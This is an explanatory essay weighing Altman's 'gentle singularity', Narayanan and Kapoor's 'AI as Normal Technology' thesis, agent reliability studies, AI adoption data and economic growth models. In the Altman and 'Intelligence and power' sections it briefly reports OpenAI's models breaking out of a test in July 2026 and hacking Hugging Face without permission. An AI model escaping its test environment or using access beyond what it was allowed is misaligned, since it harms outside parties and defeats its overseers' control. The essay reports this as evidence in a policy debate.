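overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the scores from OpenAI's post, where lower is better, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right continuation a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the mathematical model 47%, a gain of only ten percentage points between the chatbot of 2022 and a system that can do groundbreaking mathematics.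 OpenAI also reported a steep acceleration in 2026, and expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. The score alone gives little sign of what the next small drop would bring.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman's plan puts alignment first, but he doesn't say what should happen if superintelligence is ready before alignment is solved, which is the case that worries Mowshowitz.

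Ars Technica's complaint that the essay treats AI as "all upside" is less fair. Altman expected "whole classes of jobs" to disappear and some things to "go really wrong". In "Three Observations" he worried that the balance of power between capital and labour could shift badly and might need early intervention, and he floated giving everyone on earth a "compute budget".

A better objection is that Altman describes the average person's experience. He offered the industrial revolution as proof that people find new things to do, and eventually they did. But the pay of England's handloom weavers collapsed as power looms spread, and many never found work as good. By July 2026, employers in industries including technology and airlines had attributed thousands of job cuts to AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Altman answered that the world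 would be getting rich so quickly that people could "seriously entertain" new policies, but a laid-off worker would need governments to adopt one fairly soon.

Some readers who share Altman's hopes also had doubts. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please noted that he is "hardly a disinterested observer" and asked whether his timeline was too optimistic and too short.

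### The case for gradual release

Altman also argues that companies can make the change gentler by releasing AI in small steps, which is a stronger argument than the smooth curve. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In "Reflections" he called it the best way to make an AI system safe, because society gets time to adapt and the company learns from what goes wrong. The alternative is to build in private for years and then release a far more capable system to people who have never used anything like it. Millions of people learned from early ChatGPT that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong, while its mistakes were still mostly harmless.

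Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, traced iterative deployment back to OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. He now thinks that worry was misplaced. He added that iterative deployment isn't the company's only safety strategy. He expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", and he can imagine giving up some user freedom for a more resilient society. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* found these principles noticeably milder than the 2025 essay, with only passing references to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across many fields.

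Gradual release is a good way to find recoverable problems that show up in ordinary use. It can't catch a problem that arises before release, such as OpenAI's models breaking out of a test in July 2026 and hacking the company Hugging Face. It also gives people time only if the steps are far enough apart, but releasing products early brings in money that pays for the next model.

Altman's own example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling even when, on reflection, they would rather do something else. Those feeds also spread gradually, and the companies had well over a decade of experience with billions of users, but they had little reason to fix something that made so much money.

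### Altman in 2026

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put this to Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson disagreed, saying that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself, but the models in the attack were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI had been able to shut them down.

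By 6 December, Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In June 2025 he had written that we were already "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. Taken literally, his statements put the singularity in the past, the present and the future. Sanders notes that the term has no agreed threshold, which makes it hard to show that any of these statements is wrong. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) defines it as the point where change driven by AI outruns people's ability to follow it. By that definition, the singularity could hardly feel "impressive but manageable", as Altman had promised in 2025 that it would.

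Altman's policy views have changed more than the language he uses. In August he told an interviewer that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

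*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal, under which laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the common measure, but they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. A model could also become much better at hard problems without its score changing, because, according to OpenAI, letting a model reason step by step before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity.

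Landymore found it comical that the head of one of the biggest AI companies should worry that AI was moving too fast, as if nobody could do anything about it. OpenAI answers that a cautious company falls behind if it slows down alone. It says that temporarily stopping work on its strongest models in September came "at a real competitive cost". That is a reasonable argument for shared rules, though any AI company could use it to justify carrying on until the others agree.

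In the December podcast Altman said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". He thought limiting its speed and extent mattered more than letting everyone use new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had reached this conclusion with regret. He didn't think the limits had to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too. But if AI keeps improving at anything like its present rate, either people will have to get smarter extraordinarily fast or the limits will have to hold AI back for a very long time.

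## Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology"

Altman expects people to adapt to superintelligence as it arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people will adapt slowly, so AI's effects will be spread over decades. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

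Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. Narayanan has compared AI's likely effect to that of the industrial revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". The word "normal" still confuses people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that Narayanan has described a fairly near future that doesn't sound normal, in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI.

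Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI as normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. They try to describe the middle of the range of possible outcomes and give no probabilities. They decline to predict beyond the next few decades, comparing the present to the start of the industrial revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers.

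### Four stages and their speed limits

The essay separates having a technology from using it. In the law journal Jotwell's example of legal research, building a better language model is invention, turning the model into a research tool for lawyers is innovation (or application), and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, in which organisations and laws change to suit the technology.

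| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Trials of people with and without the tool | Turning a model into a dependable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Reorganising companies, laws and customs |

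The stages also slow each other down. AI companies have already trained their models on most of the internet, so Narayanan thinks AI must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars had to learn this way, and it took decades. A company can't put a car on every road until it has shown the car is safe on a few, but it needs experience of many roads to make the car safe.

The main historical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is electricity. Inventors had built electric motors by the 1880s, but factories saw little gain in productivity until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand close to the shafts. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building in the order of the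 work, which also required hiring and training people differently.

Steam also took a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found noticeable gains only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025).

The comparison with electricity is weaker for the early stages than for the late ones. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer they already own. But somebody still has to decide who checks the chatbot's work and who is to blame when it's wrong. There is some evidence that how companies organise the work matters. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared AI use in Europe and the United States, where companies can mostly buy the same products. They found large gaps, which were partly due to differences between workers and companies but were also closely linked to how companies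 manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

### Why a high score isn't a useful product

Much of the excitement about AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Narayanan doubts that they predict usefulness. He points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. People who pass the exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, so a pass is evidence of a human candidate's wider ability. Nobody knows whether the same is true for a machine trained on thousands of practice papers.

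A benchmark may also not measure what happens when an AI fails. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that tools for writing research reports have been more useful than shopping agents, because a report isn't a costly action in the real world. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user may not be able to return it, whereas a reader can ignore a bad paragraph.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what an AI can do and what it does dependably the capability–reliability gap. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they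 used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. From all this they calculated twelve measures of reliability. The simplest is whether an agent gets the same result every time:

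consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. The first always fails at the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest, so its consistency is 1 and you can learn which tasks not to give it. The second has a 90% chance of success at every task, so its consistency over many runs is 0.64 and you have to check all its work.

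Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents' confidence came closer to matching their average accuracy, but it did not become reliably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Many agents did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

This is good evidence that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable, but the overall score makes progress look slower than it was. Most models already coped well with failing tools and changed formats, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. Other parts penalise an agent for taking a different route or spending a different amount each time, which many users wouldn't mind if the answer was right. The researchers left safety out of the average because an average hides rare disasters,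 so the score doesn't show that the newest models broke the rules much less often. The researchers also used only one set-up for each benchmark, and another might give different results.

The gap must also shrink eventually. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on average can't have a consistency below 0.96. That may be enough for customer service but not for flying a plane, where American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

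AI tools need to be more reliable when nobody checks their work. Programmers adopted coding assistants quickly, despite the assistants' mistakes, because programmers could read the code before using it. If an agent works with nobody to catch its errors and has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it will finish a ten-step job correctly only about 35% of the time.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI doesn't become more powerful just by becoming more capable. The world's best surgeon can't operate in a hospital that won't let them in. Similarly, an AI needs permission, equipment, money and trust before it can change much, and people control all of these. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan was still defending this view in October 2026, in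 The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how people deploy AI than about how fast companies develop it. They want governments to help people use AI and to make society more resilient, for example by protecting the free press and training workers. Narayanan thinks many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and a few companies, and make society less resilient. He'd rather people worried about unchecked capitalism.

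The argument works well for an AI that waits for permission, but less well for one that can get what it needs without it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without anyone's permission. People may also grant access too readily. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, points out that the American military already uses AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that laws should forbid reckless uses, but recommending this doesn't show that people will do it.

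They also doubt that greater intelligence would help much with most tasks. Computers beat people at chess because human brains can't calculate far enough ahead, but Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't like that. In medical research, for instance, he thinks progress is limited by what people know.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is what people used to say about chess. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to nil. After losing to Deep Blue the next year, Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer. By around 2013, according to the reply, the human had become useless. It also cites the prediction of protein shapes, where people had got stuck at about 40% accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90%.

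Protein structure prediction and famous mathematical problems are better examples than board games. They show that human performance in at least some fields was further from the limit than it looked. Narayanan could fairly say that answers in these fields are easy to check, unlike a decision about what a company should sell next year.

### Software engineers as a test

Software engineering is a good test of whether capable AI quickly replaces workers, because AI is further along in programming than in almost any other job and few laws stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that engineers haven't been replaced because writing code was never most of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, check the result and answer for it. They call this a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has squeezed only the middle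 layer, writing the code.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. AI agents led developers to write eight times as many lines of code but to release only 30% more software.

The bottleneck formula from medical research gives a rough check on this. If writing code became eight times faster and releases rose by 30%, then writing code must have taken about 26% of the time before. That is plausible, since earlier studies of developers put the share between 9% and 61%. At 26%, even writing code instantly could raise releases by only about 36%. The calculation is crude, since agents may write longer programs than necessary and releases vary in size, but it shows why Claude can write over 90% of Anthropic's code without replacing 90% of its engineers.

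Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at layoffs that companies had blamed on AI. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts because they expected AI to help, and only 2% because of AI they were already using. New York State asks companies to say whether automation is behind a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked the box, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may have reasons not to tick it.

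The employment figures are less comforting than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software jobs is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer jobs than without AI. Some of the missing engineers may have started their own companies, which the study couldn't count. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts a gradual slowdown in hiring, which is very different from mass layoffs.

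They go further and expect demand for engineers to hold up or even grow, because people want much more software when it gets cheaper. Cheaper farming doesn't raise demand for food as much, since people can eat only so much. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

The word "won't" in their title is harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI alone won't remove the need for people at either end of the job. But one of their reasons for keeping people there is that today's AI is too unreliable to go unchecked, and better AI could change that. They reply that society could still choose to hold people accountable through laws and shared norms. Perhaps it will, but if one company stops checking its agents' work and nothing goes wrong, its competitors will be tempted to do the same.

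### How many people use AI, and how much

The most common objection to calling AI "normal" is that it has spread unusually fast. In the United States, the share of adults under 65 who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* notes that AI had spread much further three years after launch than personal computers had at the same stage.

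Narayanan and Kapoor questioned this comparison in the original essay. Personal computers were expensive, and people who bought one tended to use it a lot, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Narayanan noted that when about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, it was helping with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

That share has since grown. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts it at 6.3% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Workers reported that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours (about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week), up from 1.6%. The savings will reach 10% of working time in roughly two decades if they keep growing by the same amount each year, or in about eight years if they keep growing by the same percentage. The data cover too short a period to tell which is right, and "decades" is accurate only in the slower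 case.

Economists at the St. Louis Fed call adoption "widespread" but "shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But when the economists looked at individual tasks, such as preparing a research report, they found fewer than 3% for which more than half of the people who do the task use AI. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This fits the idea of a learning curve and suggests that use will deepen even if the models stop improving.

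Between 17% and 20% of companies used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That looks low partly because most companies are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in some part of their business, or 32% when larger employers counted for more. The figure was about 41% in November 2025 when counting workers instead of firms, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

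*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that smartphones and social media, which took off in years instead of decades, are a better comparison for AI than personal computers. That is fair for early adoption, but the paper also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption reflects institutions much more than the technology they are adopting. AI may come to do the thinking itself, whereas electricity helped people carry out their own ideas.

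### A slow average and fast sectors

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thought "normal" fitted much of the evidence so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. The number of radiologists and their wages were rising, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs are also normal effects of new technology, as with the railways and the combustion engine.

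But averages can hide large differences. In the St. Louis Fed's survey, 87.3% of computer and information research scientists used AI, compared with 10.4% of licensed practical nurses and 5.3% of animal caretakers. Crafts argued that steam's effect was slow because the industries using it were at first only a small part of the economy. By the same logic, an industry that makes up 1% of the economy could double its output and add just one percentage point to growth. So modest overall growth is weak evidence that nothing extraordinary is happening anywhere.

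Uneven adoption across sectors matters most if the fast sector is AI research itself. AI companies don't need a hospital's approval or a court's permission to let AI run experiments on their own computers. Thompson describes the fear that recursive self-improvement will advance faster than laws and governments can respond. He wrote that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this kind of self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

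AI might also speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can connect itself to a company's old software, write the training manual and answer questions from confused staff. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, adds that companies can pay people to record themselves working and train AI on the recordings. That would reduce the need to learn by doing, but it would help much less with laws or with customers who want a person to be responsible.

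theahura thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything that people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, he argues, there will be no jobs left. Narayanan again cites radiology in response. He says nobody has explained the profession's projected growth by identifying something radiologists do better than AI, so perhaps a job is more than a bundle of tasks. Radiology is a good example, but it is only one profession and a heavily regulated one, and ten years isn't long for medicine to change.

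In a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan argued that his framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He does expect jobs to change radically, and he admitted that AI researchers and programmers have had to adapt first.

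This is a more cautious position than the one he and Kapoor took in September 2025, when they wrote that their argument held even if AI learned to improve itself. The two positions can be reconciled, because most people would still go to work the day after a startling laboratory breakthrough. But Thompson worries about the following few years, and the keynote's exception leaves open what would happen then. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor think the exception is some way off. Their list of essays, *at a glance*, includes one from August 2026 in which they argue from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

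### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They have called the core of their thesis "a very weak claim", because it is only that AI affects society through a long chain of steps. Nearly everyone can agree with that, so their claim that the process takes decades is the one worth testing.

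Narayanan and Kapoor already expect AI capabilities to keep rising, so new benchmark records or another famous proof wouldn't refute "AI as Normal Technology". A disappointing model wouldn't support it either, as they told readers who had come to agree with them after the release of GPT-5.

A sudden rise in how deeply people use AI would count against "AI as Normal Technology". If the time workers save rose from 2% to 20% in two or three years, in hospitals and schools as well as software companies, adaptation would not be taking decades. Such evidence should appear sooner in software. The sandwich argument would be much weaker if releases began to rise as fast as lines of code, or if companies cut most of their engineers without making their products worse.

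They also made two narrower predictions, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both are already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which projected that AI would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. But matching them wouldn't refute a prediction that AI won't do much better. It also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, when given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in debates. Changing someone's mind in a debate doesn't show that AI can get them to act against their own interests, so that prediction hasn't failed yet either.

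Recursive self-improvement is harder to use as a test because Narayanan has already made an exception for it, but it could still help settle the dispute about bottlenecks. If AI made a laboratory's research ten times faster and the resulting models took another 20 years to change an ordinary hospital, the thesis would have about the strongest support it could get. If the models changed the hospital in two years, the thesis would have failed in the case that matters most.

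## Two calculations of how much AI could add to economic growth

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, but they don't put a figure on it. Economists who have tried get very different answers, though the low and high estimates both come from fairly ordinary economics. In the low estimate, AI raises productivity by less than 0.1% a year for a decade. In the high one, the world economy reaches what is usually defined as explosive growth, 30% a year or more, which is about ten times its recent rate.

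### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The low figure comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024. He estimated how much AI would add to total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. His method relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about small improvements:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

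If typing makes up 5% of a country's costs and becomes a fifth cheaper, the country saves 1% of its costs and can use the freed people and machines for something else. A more advanced typewriter matters only if it increases that saving.

Acemoglu put the share of tasks at 4.6% and the saving at 14.4%. Each of these is itself a product of two numbers.

To estimate the share of tasks, he started with a 2023 study that judged which tasks language models could greatly speed up. These tasks made up 19.9% of the total, weighted by their importance in the economy. He then assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of them within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision. Multiplying the two percentages gives a share of 4.6%.

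He estimated that AI saves 27% of labour costs in the affected tasks, based on early experiments with call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks and equipment is the rest, so the saving is 14.4% of their total cost.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% for the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53% to allow for tasks where success is hard to judge. By comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s raised American productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points every year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

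### Newer inputs

The 23% now looks like the weakest of the inputs. A company that wants computer vision often has to pay for cameras and a custom system, but it can rent a language model by the word, at a price that keeps falling. For most office tasks, the model's price no longer stops a company from using it, and checking the model's work and reorganising the office cost much more.

The 19.9% is out of date too. The people who made those judgments were thinking of the chatbots of 2023, not today's agents.

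*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) has better evidence on the 27%. In its experiment, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers got either no AI or one of 13 models, then did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract, which took about 26 minutes on average. Pay per task was fixed, and people with AI earned 81% more per minute, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Graders also gave their work higher marks. With each year of progress in the models, tasks took about 8% less time.

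Merali put these results into Acemoglu's formula, projected the trend forward and got a gain of about 20% over ten years, 30 times Acemoglu's figure. Much of the difference comes from how Merali used the formula. Merali left out the 23%, on the debatable but reasonable assumption that AI is so cheap that every exposed task will be worth handing over. Merali also mistakenly used the increase in output per hour where Acemoglu uses a cost saving. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast produces 175% more per hour but saves only 64% of the time on each task, and a saving can't exceed 100%.

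With 64% in place of 175%, Merali's gain falls from 20% to about 7%. The true figure could be higher if companies respond to the lower price by buying more of this kind of work. If they kept spending the same share of their money on it, the gain would be about 12%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also redid Acemoglu's calculation with different inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

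The table shows the effect of raising the inputs. It keeps labour's share of costs at 53.5% and uses the 45% of working time that AI saved in Merali's experiment.

| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Share worth handing to AI | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Merali's measured saving | 19.9% | 23% | 45% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
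| AI also pays off on every exposed task | 19.9% | 100% | 45% | 4.8% | 0.47% |
| Half of all tasks are exposed | 50% | 100% | 45% | 12% | 1.1% |
| AI does everything for free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 4.4% |

Acemoglu's result already looks low. American workers report that AI saves them 2.2% of their hours. If they used all that time to produce more, productivity would be up by about 1.2%, nearly twice his total for the decade. But they may not be using it that way, and people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without AI.

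In the last row of the table, AI does all human work at no cost, and the formula still gives growth of only 4.4% a year. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula is meant for small changes. But no inputs can make the formula produce explosive growth, because it counts only the saving from doing today's work more cheaply.

Critics think Acemoglu's estimate leaves out too much. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he began with four ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate covers two of them, AI taking over tasks and AI helping people with the tasks they keep. It leaves out improvements in what machines already do and new kinds of work. It also leaves out faster research, which optimists are counting on most. Acemoglu could answer that he was forecasting only ten years ahead, and that new discoveries will take longer than that to affect the economy.

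### When money can buy workers

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, made the opposite case for Open Philanthropy. It starts from a textbook production function, an equation for how much an economy produces:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents vary a bit between countries, but they add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. For example, giving every worker a second computer doesn't help much if they already have a good one.

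This is why investment alone can't keep a rich country growing quickly. Even though it can always build more machines, it can't expand its adult population at will. In the long run, growth per person has to come from better technology.

Now suppose AI can do any job a person can. A company that wants more labour can buy computers and robots, so L becomes something money can buy, just like K. Call the whole stock of machines and artificial workers X. Since doubling X now doubles output, the equation becomes much simpler:

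Y = A × X

growth rate of X = share of output reinvested × A − wear and tear

Suppose a set of machines costs $100,000 and produces $40,000 worth of goods a year, and the owners spend half of that on more machines. Ignoring wear, the stock grows by 20% a year. It can keep growing at that rate because the new machines also do the work of the people who would otherwise be needed to run them, so returns no longer diminish.

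That growth is fast but steady. It accelerates when the artificial workers also do research, because more output funds more researchers, who raise A, and a higher A raises the growth rate. If better technology lets the same $100,000 of machines produce $80,000 a year, growth rises from 20% to 40%.

For instance, suppose that each time the stock doubles, the extra research shortens the next doubling by 16%. If growth starts at 20% a year, the first doubling takes 3.8 years, the second 3.2, the third 2.7, and so on. The total never exceeds about 24 years, however many doublings there are. Output would become infinite by then, which is impossible, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

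New ideas get harder to find, as sceptics often point out, but in this model that only delays the acceleration. If each advance takes some fixed percentage more research than the last, the number of researchers eventually grows fast enough to compensate, because better technology also makes researchers cheaper to build.

Davidson thought the same mechanism explained why growth sped up over most of the last 10,000 years. Karnofsky described this as a loop between food, people and ideas. With AI, computers take the place of additional people in the loop.

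Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed this argument and nine objections to it in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but didn't think anyone should be highly confident of it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model that also accounts for the cost of automating tasks. People invest in computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. The model includes "adjustment costs", because building ten data centres in a year costs more than building one a year for ten years. Users can change the assumptions to see what they imply, but the model is a poor way to find out whether those assumptions are true.

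### The last human tasks

All of this depends on AI doing every essential job. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows what happens if it doesn't, building on an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Farming became vastly more productive, but the whole economy didn't grow as fast as farming did, because food got cheaper and people spent a larger share of their money on things that hadn't improved as much. The paper concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

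The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives modern examples. Televisions have become cheap, but they can't replace nurses or teachers. Healthcare and education therefore take up a growing share of income, and their slow progress holds back growth.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, it can't make up for the shortage at all, just as spare wheels can't replace a car's missing engine. When σ is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume, output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is infinite. They call the scarce tasks "weak links".

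Take an economy in which people do everything. Then let AI do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities, and let everyone move to the tasks that remain. If h is the share of tasks that people still do, output can rise by at most:

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 18 times | 100 times |
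| 99% | 100 times | 316 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

It is the same idea as the bottleneck formula for drug development, except that people can move to where they are needed. The sceptics are right that there is a ceiling in every row except the last. But some of these ceilings are extremely high, and an economy 18 times as large as today's would be a revolution. Whether the growth would be explosive depends on how long it takes. Over a century it is 2.9% a year, and over 20 years it is about 15% a year.

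So the speed at which AI takes over tasks matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimated from past data that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped doing so in 1950 and only improved the machines they had, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. These numbers are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement the two economists themselves call "heroic".

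They then simulated the future. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth speeds up, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where machines have taken over tasks unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in this extreme case, that takes more than 30 years, because incomes explode only after AI has taken over the last weak links.

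Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the use of history. According to the post, Charles Jones has machines taking over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, with σ at 0.2. The blogger is right that σ stops mattering once AI has taken over the weak links, as the last row of the table shows. But the blogger also thinks the low σ causes nearly all of the slow growth, which is doubtful. In the formula above, the ceiling rises by 2.6% a year at Jones's values. Raising σ to 0.5 increases that only to 4.1%. If AI took over 20% of the remaining tasks each year, with σ still at 0.2, the ceiling would rise by 32% a year.

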